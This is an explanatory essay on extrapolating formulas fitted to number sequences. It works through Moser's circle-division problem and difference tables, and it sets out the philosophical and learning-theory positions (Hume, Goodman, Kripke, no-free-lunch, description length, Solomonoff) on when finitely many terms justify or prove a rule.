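# Does a formula that fits a series hold beyond the examples it was fitted to?

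## What does it mean for a formula to fit a series, and to extrapolate?

A series here means a list of numbers in a fixed order, such as 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. Mathematicians usually call this a sequence. A formula fits the series when it gives the known term at each known position, as n² gives 1 at position 1, 4 at position 2 and 9 at position 3. People mostly fit formulas to find terms they do not have. A pupil with a "what comes next?" puzzle wants the sixth number, and a forecaster with a few years of AI test scores wants the scores of systems that nobody has built yet. Both extrapolate, which means they apply a formula beyond the examples they used to choose it. A perfect fit to those examples does not guarantee that the next value will be right.

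Most of the formulas at issue are closed-form rules, meaning finite formulas that give any term directly from its position. A recurrence instead computes each term from earlier ones ("double the last number"), so finding the hundredth term requires computing the ninety-ninth first. Mathematicians use the phrase "closed form" loosely, which led Chow to propose a precise definition in *What is a closed-form number?* Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, still found no general agreement. They settled on finite expressions built from ordinary numbers, constants such as π and a list of standard functions, and excluded infinite series, limits and unevaluated integrals. The two formulas in the example below qualify on any reading.

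### Points on a circle

In a puzzle named after Leo Moser, the solver marks n points on a circle, joins every pair with a straight line (a chord), and counts the regions inside. The points are placed so that no three chords cross at the same spot. One point gives 1 region, two give 2, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16. Moser, a Canadian mathematician, used the puzzle in 1949 to warn against generalising from a few cases.

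The obvious formula is doubling, 2^(n−1). But a polynomial of degree four, a quartic, fits the same five terms:

(n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 24) / 24

At n = 5, the formula gives (625 − 750 + 575 − 90 + 24) / 24 = 384 / 24 = 16, as it should. It looks contrived, but it is the right formula for the circle. Six points give 31 regions, where doubling predicts 32. G'Day Math's *Trusting Patterns and Not Trusting Patterns* (2022) points out that a drawing with six evenly spaced points shows only 30, because three chords meet at the centre and one region disappears.

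A short argument gives the number of regions for every n. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote it down and credited it to A. Blokhuis (Dijkstra (1986), in *A solution designed by A. Blokhuis*). The empty circle is one region. Each new chord adds one region, plus one more for every chord it crosses, so the number of regions is 1 + chords + crossings. Each pair of points yields one chord. Each set of four points yields exactly one crossing, because only one of the three ways to pair them off produces chords that meet inside the circle. Six points have 15 pairs and 15 sets of four, which gives 1 + 15 + 15 = 31 regions. For general n, the sum is the quartic.

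The argument also explains why doubling seemed right. The count is the sum of the first five entries in a row of Pascal's triangle, and each full row adds up to a power of two. For up to five points, the row has at most five entries, so the sum includes all of them. The row for six points is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, so the sum leaves out the last 1 and the count is 31 instead of 32.

The same five numbers can also come from quantities that have nothing to do with a circle. Repeatedly folding a sheet of paper in half gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 layers, so the quartic would get the sixth term wrong. The number of divisors of n factorial (the product 1 × 2 × … × n), a series that Mahony also works with in *The next number in the sequence*, runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 30. The circle, folding and divisor series share their first five terms, but each has a different sixth term.

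### The difference table

An old method for continuing a series by hand is to write the terms in a row, the differences between neighbouring terms in the row below, the differences of those differences in the next row, and so on. In the table below, each entry in a lower row is the number above and to its right minus the number directly above it. Plain figures come from the five known terms, and bold figures depend on an assumption.

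| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **31** | **57** |
| First differences | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | **15** | **26** | |
| Second differences | 1 | 2 | 4 | **7** | **11** | | |
| Third differences | 1 | 2 | **3** | **4** | | | |
| Fourth differences | 1 | **1** | **1** | | | | |

Five terms leave a single entry in the fourth row of differences, a 1. Assuming that this row stays at 1 is equivalent to assuming that the series follows a quartic, because taking differences lowers a polynomial's degree by one, and four rounds reduce a quartic to a constant. Each row above is then extended by adding the new entry in the row below to its own last entry. The third row continues with 2 + 1 = 3, the second with 4 + 3 = 7, and the first with 8 + 7 = 15, so the next term is 16 + 15 = 31. Repeating the additions gives 4, 11 and 26 in those rows, and 57 as the following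 term.

G'Day Math asks readers, as an exercise, whether the difference table of the doubling numbers ever reaches a constant row. It never does, because the differences of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and each row below repeats the same pattern with one fewer term. With doubling, the fourth row would go 1, 2, 4, and adding upward from there gives 32 and then 64. So the whole disagreement between the two formulas comes from the second entry of the fourth row, which is either 1 or 2, and the five known terms do not determine which.

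### Any next term at all

That entry could just as well be −11, or a million. To see this in formulas, take the quartic and add

c(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5)

where c is any constant. At n = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 one of the brackets is zero, so the addition changes nothing and the fit stays perfect. At n = 6 the brackets multiply to 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. The sixth term becomes 31 + 120c, and whoever picks c picks the sixth term.

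A sixth term of 32 requires c = 1/120, and the 30 of the divisor series requires c = −1/120. Mahony wanted 33, which requires c = 1/60, and printed the polynomial in full. Scientific American's *Fibonacci Forgeries* (1995) retells the doctrine of Carl Linderholm's comic textbook *Mathematics Made Difficult* (1971) that the next term of any series is always 19. A sixth term of 19 requires 120c = −12, so c = −1/10, and the formula then gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 19, −15. This formula fits the five known terms exactly, as doubling does.

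Setting c to 1/120 makes the polynomial produce the 32, but it then gives 63 where doubling gives 64. Mahony fitted a polynomial to seven doubling terms and got 127 for the eighth instead of 128. Each additional term corrects the polynomial at one position, but it is wrong again at the next.

The trick works for any series. G'Day Math continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 17, and gives a polynomial whose first five values are 10, 1, 13, 5 and 19, the alphabet positions of the letters in JAMES. It doesn't require polynomials either. ThatsMaths' *What's the Next Number?* (2022) does the same with the sinc function, a fading wave that can be centred so that it equals 1 at one chosen whole number and 0 at all the others. Adding together one such wave for each position, scaled to the term wanted there, produces a function that passes through any finite list of numbers.

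Many different rules agree with the same finite set of examples, which is called underdetermination. In practice, a person or a program picks the formula from a hypothesis class, the set of formulas under consideration, and the prediction depends heavily on that class. Among polynomials of degree at most four, exactly one matches the five circle terms, and it predicts 31. If degree five is also allowed, there is a match for every value of c, so the five terms no longer determine the next one. Among formulas of the form a × b^(n−1), the first two terms already force a = 1 and b = 2.

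In that last class, the third, fourth and fifth terms could have contradicted the formula but didn't. The quartic never faced such a test, since some polynomial of degree at most four passes through any five numbers. Doubling passed the test, but it is still the wrong rule for the circle. The quartic is justified by the counting argument, which shows that the degree is four, so five terms are enough to determine the formula. Without such an argument, people usually prefer simple rules, but even that may not single out one rule. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, builds series tests that include an item only if all the simplest or nearly simplest programs matching the shown terms agree on what follows. The letters a, b, b, c, c fail this condition because "the nth letter n times" continues with c, while "one a, then every letter twice" continues with d.

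### Inside and outside the fitted range

The fitted range is the span of positions or input values that the examples cover, here 1 to 5. Interpolation means predicting values inside that range, and extrapolation means predicting values outside it. A circle can't have four and a half points, but if the same five numbers were the weights of a growing culture at hours 1 to 5, the quartic would give 11.34 at 4.5 hours and doubling would give 11.31. The two curves differ by less than 0.03 everywhere between hours 1 and 5, so for interpolation it barely matters which one is right. But they give 256 and 512 at hour 10, and 5,036 and 524,288 at hour 20.

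*Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) therefore advises collecting enough data to turn the problem into an interpolation. This is sound advice where it is possible to follow. It doesn't help with an endless series, which always has more terms than anyone has collected, and it doesn't help forecasters much, because next year is by definition outside the range of their data.

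When a formula has several inputs, the fitted range is a region. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) reports a small test of extrapolation beyond such a region. The researchers generated data from y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ plus a little noise, with every input between 0 and 1, and fitted two models. One was a tree model whose predictions cannot leave the range of its training outputs, which here reach about 6. The other added a Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting method, to the same tree. The two did about equally well on new inputs between 0 and 1. On inputs between 1.3 and 2.0, the true values start at 7.8, higher than the plain tree can predict, and its errors were much larger than the other model's. The plain tree could not represent a function that keeps rising, and no test inside the fitted range would have revealed this.

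The definition becomes less useful when there are very many inputs. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a case as interpolation if it lies within the convex hull of the examples, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. They show that with more than about 100 inputs, a new case almost never lies within this hull. An image recogniser therefore extrapolates practically all the time, often successfully, and they doubt that the distinction is much of a guide to how well a model will generalise. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) offers a way to reconcile this success with the definition. Realistic data lie near a much thinner surface within the space of possible inputs, and a case outside the hull can still sit between known examples along that surface. A series doesn't have this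 problem because its only input is the position n, so the hull is just the stretch from the first known position to the last.

Machine-learning researchers more often say "out-of-distribution", which describes test cases drawn from a different range or source than the training cases. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) equates detecting such cases with telling extrapolation from interpolation, but a case can be out-of-distribution and still lie inside the fitted range. Suppose someone fits the quartic to irregularly placed points for n from 1 to 10 and then tries it on a regular hexagon. Six is inside the fitted range, but the formula gives 31 and the correct count is 30, because the hexagon's points are regularly spaced. For cases outside the fitted range, *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves guarantees that hold only under stated assumptions about the regularity of the function being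 learned, and the distance they cover depends on that regularity.

### Three ways to fail

A prediction outside the fitted range can go wrong because the rule itself is wrong, as with the rule that the number of regions in the circle doubles each time. A sixth drawing or knowledge of how the regions arise would have helped, but recounting the first five drawings or doing the arithmetic more carefully would not.

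Extrapolation can also go wrong when the formula has the right form but slightly wrong constants. This is mostly a problem for measurements, not whole-number puzzles, whose constants can be solved for exactly. If a culture truly doubles every hour and noisy weighing suggests a factor of 2.02, the fitted curve is 4% too high at hour 5 and 21% too high at hour 20. Better data within the same range do help here. Miscopying a constant has a similar effect. According to MathWorld, the mathematician Richard Guy printed the circle quartic with 24 in place of 23 in a 1990 paper on deceptive patterns. That version predicts 32.5 regions for six points, but it is already wrong at n = 1, so a single check reveals the error.

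Finally, someone can have the right rule, including its constants, and still apply it incorrectly. For example, adding the 108 instead of subtracting it when calculating the quartic at n = 6 gives 40. Machines also make this kind of mistake. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports that accuracy at addition still collapsed on numbers longer than those in training, even when the machines were given an explicit description of the rule.

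The wrong answer alone does not always show which of these happened. An answer of 32 for six points may come from doubling, or from using the correct quartic but adding the final 24 twice. Testing seven points distinguishes the two errors, because doubling gives 64 and the quartic with the extra 24 gives 58.

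## What could justify choosing one fitting formula over the others?

Doubling fits the five circle terms, but for any sixth number, some polynomial also fits those five terms and gives that number next. Predicting a particular sixth number therefore requires a reason other than the fit. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether such a reason exists. In the 1960s mathematicians began to study the narrower question of how many mistakes a predictor can make before finding the true rule, assuming that rule is among the candidates.

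### Hume's bread

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a chapter of a 1748 book, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why people who have been nourished by earlier loaves of bread expect the next one to nourish them too. Their experience is only of the earlier loaves. Hume recognised two kinds of reasoning that might justify the expectation. Demonstrative reasoning, as in geometry, reaches conclusions that nobody can deny without contradiction. It cannot justify the expectation, because the course of nature could change without any contradiction. Hume could easily imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. Reasoning from experience cannot justify the expectation either, because it always supposes that the future will resemble the past, and using experience to support that supposition is "evidently going in a circle".

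In *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson breaks the argument into numbered premises, which makes it easier to see what each critic denies. Immanuel Kant held that pure thought can establish some truths about the world, including that events have causes. Other philosophers try to demonstrate only that the next loaf will probably nourish. Hume himself thought that people who have eaten enough loaves expect nourishment out of habit, with no argument to support the expectation.

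Hume exempted arithmetic and geometry from his doubts about induction because thought alone can establish their truths. In the circle puzzle, the counting argument is a proof of this kind, and it covers every number of points. But someone who has only the five drawings is extrapolating from past cases, like the eater of bread in Hume's example.

### Goodman's emeralds

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that even if Hume's problem were solved and the future were certain to resemble the past, we would still not know what to predict. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is first observed before some future date and is green, or is not observed before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Emeralds dug up after the date will be green if the future resembles the past in greenness, but blue if it resembles the past in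 grueness.

Goodman argued that whether a word needs a date in its definition depends on which words one starts with. This was his answer to the obvious complaint that "grue" is a trick word with a date hidden inside. Let "bleen" mean blue if observed before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before the date, and bleen if not", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in it.

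Number series have the same problem without any invented words. "Double each time" and "double up to the fifth term, then follow the circle-division series" both describe 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) treat Goodman's riddle as a problem of description, in which we must specify which of the many patterns in the data we mean before we can justify extending it.

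### Kripke's addition

The American philosopher Saul Kripke published *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* in 1982. His example is a person who has never added a number as large as 57 and now faces 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant a different operation, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

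Every sum the person has done agrees with quus. The sceptic is asking what the person was doing in those sums, so insisting on doing the same thing as before doesn't answer the question. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke: "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples."

Kripke's problem resembles Hume's, but it concerns meaning rather than prediction. Hume assumed that the next loaf of bread will either nourish or not, and asked what justifies predicting which. Kripke's sceptic grants that the person has a perfect memory and makes no arithmetical mistakes, and accepts that 68 and 57 sum to 125, but asks what makes it true that the person meant addition and not quaddition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* therefore classes the problem as metaphysical. If no fact settles what the person meant, there is no right answer that better evidence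 could reveal.

For a series, Hume's question applies when something other than a person will supply the next term, such as a circle that nobody has drawn yet. Kripke's applies when a teacher writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and tells the class to carry on in the same way, and it asks what fact about the teacher makes 10 correct. Some philosophers doubt that the two questions can be separated so cleanly. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, introduces a dispute about this between Alexander Miller, who defends the metaphysical reading, and Hannah Ginsborg, who thinks the problem starts with knowledge, because the person cannot show that 125 conforms to earlier uses of the sign.

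One natural reply is that the person would have answered 125 if anyone had asked earlier, and that this disposition is the missing fact. Kripke objected that people's dispositions are finite, since nobody could add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, and that people are disposed to make mistakes. He gave up the search for a fact about the individual and proposed instead that a community counts someone as meaning addition when the person's answers agree with everyone else's often enough. James Shaw, another contributor to Verheggen's volume, proposes that the person meant addition because addition is the most regular way to continue the sums already done. This appeals to something like simplicity, as does the usual reply to Goodman.

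### No free lunch

In the 1990s, the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved the best-known result about what prediction methods can achieve without a preference such as one for simplicity. According to *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, for any two learning methods there are "as many" possible truths that favour one as favour the other, if the methods are tested only on cases outside the training data. Researchers call this a no-free-lunch theorem.

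Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example in which someone guesses each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the previous days. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A method of guessing must specify a guess for each of seven situations (one on the first morning, two on the second, and four on the third), so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

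Anyone who knows the method and which of its guesses were right can reconstruct the three mornings. So whatever the method, each of the eight possible patterns of right and wrong guesses matches exactly one of the eight histories. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average, and "expect more of the same" does no better than "expect a change".

Treating all histories as equally likely is a strong assumption. After two tasty mornings, a third tasty morning is then as likely as a tasteless one, and the same is true after two tasteless mornings. Past mornings carry no information about the next, so the assumption makes learning impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also cite a result from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz that applies to formulas. If every endless series of zeros and ones is equally likely, then with probability 1 no computer program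 generates the series. Averaging over all series with equal weight thus means averaging almost entirely over series that have no formula to find.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, rejects the complaint. He writes that he uses the equal weighting as a mathematical tool and does not claim that the world is like that. He also proves a second version, which averages over all the ways of assigning probabilities to truths, and the methods tie again. Anyone defending a particular method therefore has to name the kind of order it exploits, not just say that the real world is more orderly than a coin toss. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that methods need an assumption, but they find the second average no better motivated than the first, since it gives equal weight to every assignment of probabilities without a reason.

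They keep a weaker statement that needs no averaging. For any method that uses only data, there is a situation where it does badly and some other method does well. They conclude that many standard methods should not be judged as if they used only data. These methods also take a hypothesis class as input, and theory can justify their performance only relative to that class. For example, the five circle terms determine a sixth only after someone limits the degree of the polynomial.

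### Simplicity, measured in bits

Most people would choose the class of formulas by preferring simple ones. But "simple" has several meanings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* mentions fewer kinds of entity, fewer adjustable parameters and more unified explanations, among others. Minimum description length, which the computer scientist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, replaces these with one measure. It counts the bits (zeros and ones) needed to write down a formula, adds the bits needed to list its errors, and selects the formula with the smallest total.

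Suppose a page lists 20 whole numbers between 0 and 255. Eighteen of them follow 3n + 2, and the other two are misprints. A number in this range takes 8 bits to write and a position in the list takes 5, so recording an exception takes 13. Suppose also that a polynomial's degree takes 5 bits, each coefficient takes 8, and the number of exceptions takes 5.

| Description | Bits for the rule | Bits for the errors | Total |
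|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, just the 20 numbers | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| A constant that matches one term | 13 | 252 | 265 |
| 3n + 2 with two exceptions | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| A polynomial of degree 19 through every number | at least 165 | 5 | at least 170 |

The straight line gives by far the shortest description, even though it gets two numbers wrong. The degree-19 polynomial has no errors, but it takes more bits than copying out the list. No polynomial of a degree in between does better than the line. Matching the 18 good terms and one misprint requires degree 18, which means 17 more coefficients than the line and adds 136 bits to save 13.

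This gives a clear reason to treat the misprints as misprints, and a sense in which the degree-19 polynomial contains no pattern. To justify believing that the twenty-first number will be 65, we still need an argument that connects short descriptions with correct predictions.

### The halving bound

The connection starts from a simple case with no preference for short rules. A predictor has a list of N candidate rules, one of which is true, and must predict each term of a series before seeing it. The predictor works out the next term under every rule on the list and chooses the most common answer. After seeing the real term, the predictor crosses out every rule that was wrong.

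Suppose the prediction was a mistake. The rules that survive are those that voted for the correct term. They can't outnumber the rules that voted for the winning, wrong term, so they make up at most half of the list. Each mistake thus cuts the list at least in half, and after m mistakes at most N/2^m rules remain. The true rule is never wrong and never leaves the list, so at least one rule remains:

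N/2^m ≥ 1, which gives 2^m ≤ N, and so m ≤ log₂ N.

With a million candidates, log₂ N is just under 20, so the predictor makes at most 19 mistakes in the endless series. The derivation uses no probabilities. It also partly answers Hume's question about what a hundred uniform instances could provide that a single one does not, because each of the other ninety-nine is another chance to eliminate candidates.

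The bound limits the number of mistakes but not their timing. If the list contains both "double each time" and "double each time up to the millionth term, then print zeros", the first million terms fit both rules. The predictor may go a million terms without an error and still be wrong at the next one. Until the only rules left on the list agree on every later term, or only one rule is left, nobody can tell whether the last mistake has already occurred. Even when one rule is left, it is certain to be right only if the true rule was on the list to begin with.

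The bound is compatible with no free lunch because it is informative only if we assume enough to leave most possible histories off the list. If the list contains every possible history of the three breakfasts, then N = 8 and the predictor makes at most log₂ 8 = 3 mistakes in three guesses, which guarantees nothing.

Other results guarantee only that the predictor will do nearly as well as the best candidate, without assuming that any candidate is true. Schurz based an answer to Hume on such guarantees. Wolpert accepts the mathematics but not Schurz's conclusion. He points out that these strategies are also wrong half the time when averaged over every possible series, and that the guarantee weakens as the number of candidates grows. In his view, they provide little support for the way scientists actually choose theories.

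### From a list to every computable rule

Assuming a finite list is hard to defend when nobody knows anything about the series. In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed including every rule that a computer program can express. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have equal weight. Solomonoff gave a program of K bits the weight 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the weight. If the programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1.

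The halving argument then applies to the programs' total weight instead of their number. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, so after m mistakes at most 2^−m is left. That remainder includes the true program's weight of 2^−K, so m is at most K. If a 50-bit program generates the series, there are at most 50 mistakes, however long the series runs. Solomonoff's own version predicts with probabilities, and its guarantee also covers series that are partly random, provided a program can compute the probabilities involved.

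This links short descriptions to correct predictions without requiring the world to favour simple rules. There will be few mistakes if the true rule is short, but there may be many if it is long. Some bias of this general kind is also unavoidable, because any way of spreading a total weight of 1 over infinitely many rules must give very little weight to almost all of them, including nearly every very long program.

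No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly. It would have to determine which programs will eventually print a next term and which will run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in general. Real systems can only approximate the method, usually by returning to a restricted class of candidates.

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied how anyone could learn a language from examples. His learner names a rule after each new item of data. It identifies the rule in the limit if its guesses eventually settle on a correct rule and never change again, even if it makes many mistakes first. For a series, this is easy whenever a computer can list the candidate rules and work out the terms of each. The learner always names the first rule on the list that agrees with every term so far. If the true rule is at place k, only k − 1 rules come before it. Each wrong one disagrees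 with the series somewhere, and the learner drops it when that term arrives.

This recipe can be much slower than voting. With a million candidates, it may make 999,999 wrong predictions, while voting makes at most 19. Gold also showed that no computable learner identifies every computable series in the limit. And as with the halving bound, nothing shows when the learner has settled on its final rule. After it has named the same rule for a thousand terms, it may have finished, or the next term may refute that rule.

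Barman and colleagues maintain that learning in the limit does not answer Kripke. Gold's learner would find out about quus as soon as someone told it that 68 + 57 is 5, but Kripke asks what would make that person right or wrong.

### Simple in which language?

All the bit counts above depend on the notation used to write the rules, and Goodman's trick works on notations too. In the scheme used for the misprinted list, each number takes 8 bits. Ignoring the symbols between the numbers, doubling takes 16 bits, for the starting value and the factor, and the circle quartic takes 48, for five coefficients and a divisor. But a mathematician who often works with Pascal's triangle might use a notation with a built-in symbol for "the sum of the first k entries in the row". In that notation the circle rule needs only the number 5, which takes 8 bits, so it is shorter than doubling. Choosing the shorter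 rule therefore predicts a sixth term of 32 in the first notation and 31 in the second.

A defender of simplicity can insist that the new symbol's definition be included in the count. That deals with notations invented after the fact to make a favourite formula look short. It is less convincing against someone who started with the other notation, because they can ask for the definition of exponentiation to be counted too.

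The choice of language matters less for long series. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in any other through a translator of fixed length. So the shortest description of a series in one language exceeds the shortest in the other by at most that length, however long the series is. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, a rule that is 10,000 bits shorter than its rival in one language is still shorter in the other. Given enough data, people using different languages will come to agree. But with only five terms, the gap between doubling and the quartic is 32 bits, far less than the length of any realistic translator, so which rule is shorter depends on the language.

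The circle series is the other standard objection to preferring short descriptions, because the shorter formula in ordinary notation is wrong. Doubling fails at the sixth, seventh and eighth terms, which are 31, 57 and 99, and each failure adds a 13-bit exception. After seven terms, doubling with its exceptions takes 16 + 26 = 42 bits, still fewer than the quartic's 48. After the eighth it takes 55, and the quartic becomes the shorter description. The preference for short descriptions therefore leads to the right formula eventually, as the halving bound allows, but too late for someone who needed only the sixth term.

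Simple formulas may well have usually turned out right in the past, but using that record to justify choosing one now is again circular in Hume's sense, because it assumes that a pattern in the cases already examined extends to the next one.

### Simplicity as protection against noise

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defended simplicity without assuming anything about how simple nature is. Their argument applies to measurements, which contain random error. A formula with many adjustable constants can fit the errors in the data at hand. New data will have different errors, so fitting the old ones, which statisticians call overfitting, makes predictions worse.

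Forster and Sober relied on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike that quantifies the effect. If L is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting formula of a given type assigns to the data, and k is the number of constants adjusted to reach that fit, then L − k estimates how well the fitted formula will predict new data of the same kind. The estimate subtracts k because, on average, each adjusted constant improves the fit to the old data by half a unit by matching noise, and worsens the prediction of new data by another half unit.

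For example, suppose the squared errors, in units of the noise variance, add up to 18 for a straight line and 16 for a cubic. With normally distributed noise, L is minus half of this sum, apart from a term that both formulas share. The line has two constants and scores −9 − 2 = −11, while the cubic has four and scores −8 − 4 = −12. The line should therefore predict better, even though the cubic fits better.

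This is a real reason to prefer fewer constants, and it depends less on notation, because renaming a formula doesn't change how many constants someone adjusted. It doesn't apply to formulas with no constants left to adjust, such as doubling and the quartic once they are written out, or to data without noise. It also can't decide between formulas that have the same number of constants and fit equally well, even when their forecasts differ greatly. Suppose we have measurements from hours 1 to 5 and compare a straight line with a formula that follows the same line until hour 5 and stays flat afterwards. Both have two adjustable constants and fit the measurements equally well, so they get the same score, but their forecasts for hour 20 are very different. Forster himself wrote in 2000 that errors of extrapolation differ from errors in estimating constants, and that the standard ways of choosing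 a model mainly account for the latter.

### Guarantees for test cases like the training cases

Much of machine-learning theory consists of guarantees that a rule which fits its examples will also do well on new ones. In a basic version, there are again a million candidate rules, one of them true, but the examples are now random draws from some source. A rule that is wrong on more than 1% of cases from this source agrees with a single random example less than 99% of the time, so the probability that it agrees with 1,850 of them is below 0.99^1850, or about 8 in a billion. There are fewer than a million such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all 1,850 examples is under 1%. Someone who picks a rule that fits all the examples can therefore be more than 99% confident that it is right on at least 99% of cases from the source.

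The guarantee applies to cases from the same source as the examples. Suppose the source picks positions at random between 1 and 100, the true rule is n², and one candidate formula is n² up to position 100 and zero after that. This candidate fits every example the source can produce, so its error rate is zero. The guarantee holds for it even though it is wrong at every position after 100, because the error rate covers only positions the source can pick.

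Even inside the range, the guarantee may be weaker than it seems. Wolpert complains that tests of this kind mix up recall of old cases with generalisation to new ones. With only 100 positions, 1,850 random draws will almost certainly include every position, so a table of the terms seen would pass as well as any formula. With a million positions, the same draws cover less than 0.2% of them, so the guarantee does apply to unseen terms. Wolpert prefers to leave the training cases out of the test. This separates recall from generalisation, but the new cases can still lie between old ones.

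Drawing the examples from all positions, without an upper limit, does not ensure that a formula holds far along the series. No source can give infinitely many positions equal probability, since the probabilities must add up to 1. Every source therefore has some position beyond which less than 1% of its cases fall. A formula can be wrong at every position after that and still be right in over 99% of the cases drawn.

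## When do finitely many terms prove a formula?

Counting the regions in five drawings of the circle is enough to determine the number of regions for every n, but only because the counting argument has already shown that the formula is a quartic. Similarly, for many series that follow recurrences, checking a few terms can be enough to prove a formula once we have proved which class it belongs to.

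### Polynomials of bounded degree

Two polynomials of degree at most d are equal if they have the same value at d + 1 different points. Their difference is also a polynomial of degree at most d, and it is zero at all d + 1 points. A polynomial of degree at most d has no more than d zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so the difference must be zero everywhere.

The circle count is 1 + C(n,2) + C(n,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n points. The highest-degree term, C(n,4) = n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, has degree four. So any polynomial of degree at most four that matches the count for five values of n is the same polynomial, perhaps written differently.

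Someone who had proved only the formula's degree could recover the whole formula by counting regions in drawings. A circle with zero to four points has 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions. The first entries in the rows of the difference table for these counts are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. *Ansatz in a Nutshell* (Krityakierne and Thanatipanonda, 2022) proves that these entries are the coefficients of C(n,0), C(n,1), C(n,2), C(n,3) and C(n,4), which again gives 1 + C(n,2) + C(n,4).

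Sums of powers are another case where the degree is easy to bound. Going from 1² + 2² + … + n² to the next sum adds (n+1)², which has degree two. Taking differences lowers the degree by one, so the sum has degree three. The formula n(n+1)(2n+1)/6 also has degree three, and it gives the correct sums 0, 1, 5 and 14 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is enough to prove it for every n.

### Recurrences with constant coefficients

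In a linear recurrence with constant coefficients, each term is a sum of fixed multiples of the terms just before it. The recurrence's order is the number of earlier terms it uses. Doubling has order one, and the Fibonacci rule, which adds the last two terms, has order two.

If one series obeys such a recurrence of order r, another obeys one of order s, and their first r + s terms agree, the two series are equal. Each recurrence can be rewritten as an operation that turns its series into zeros. For doubling, the operation subtracts twice each term from the next. Applying both operations to the difference between the two series gives only zeros, because each operation eliminates one of the series and, with constant coefficients, it doesn't matter which is applied first. The difference therefore obeys a recurrence of order r + s. Its first r + s terms are zero, and every later term is a sum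 of multiples of the r + s terms before it, so all its terms are zero.

The quartic obeys a recurrence of order five, because its fifth differences are zero:

a(n) = 5a(n−1) − 10a(n−2) + 10a(n−3) − 5a(n−4) + a(n−5)

For the sixth term this gives 80 − 80 + 40 − 10 + 1 = 31. Doubling has order one, so six matching terms would have proved the two series equal. They match for five terms, the longest run possible for two different series of these orders.

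Multiplying two such series, of orders r and s, term by term gives another of order at most r × s. Many identities can therefore be proved by checking a few cases. If F(n) is the nth Fibonacci number, the identity F(n−1)F(n+1) − F(n)² = (−1)ⁿ involves two products of order at most four and a series of order one, so checking nine consecutive cases proves it. Zeilberger (2011) describes the method in *The C-finite Ansatz* under the heading "You (Often) CAN generalize from FINITELY Many Cases", and complains that journals keep publishing elegant proofs of such results without mentioning that they are routine.

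To use this on an unfamiliar series, we first have to prove that it obeys some recurrence of limited order. In counting problems, the transfer-matrix method often provides that proof. For example, in a string of zeros and ones with no two ones side by side, a 0 can be followed by either digit, but a 1 only by a 0. If we count the strings ending in 0 and those ending in 1 separately, the two counts for each length are fixed linear combinations of the two counts for the previous length, so the total obeys a recurrence of order at most two.

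There are 2, 3, 5 and 8 such strings of lengths 1 to 4. The Fibonacci rule, which has order two, fits these numbers. Since 2 + 2 = 4 terms are enough, the rule holds for every length. *An Experimental Mathematics Approach to Several Combinatorial Problems* (2020) relies on the same guarantee to justify fitting a recurrence to a few computed terms.

### Coefficients that change with n

The factorials obey a(n) = n × a(n−1), where the multiplier is a polynomial in n instead of a constant. With polynomial coefficients, knowing the order is no longer enough. Suppose the difference c(n) between two series obeys

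(n − 1000) × c(n) = c(n−1)

and c(0) = 0. Then c(1), c(2) and so on up to c(999) are all zero. At n = 1000 the equation becomes 0 × c(1000) = 0, which is true for any value of c(1000). The two series can agree on a thousand terms and then part, although the recurrence has order one. Ekhad, Yang and Zeilberger (2017), in *Automated Proofs of Many Conjectured Recurrences in the OEIS*, make the point with a breakdown at 10^1000000. A rigorous check therefore needs the actual recurrence for the difference, and has to continue past the last whole number at which its leading coefficient is zero.

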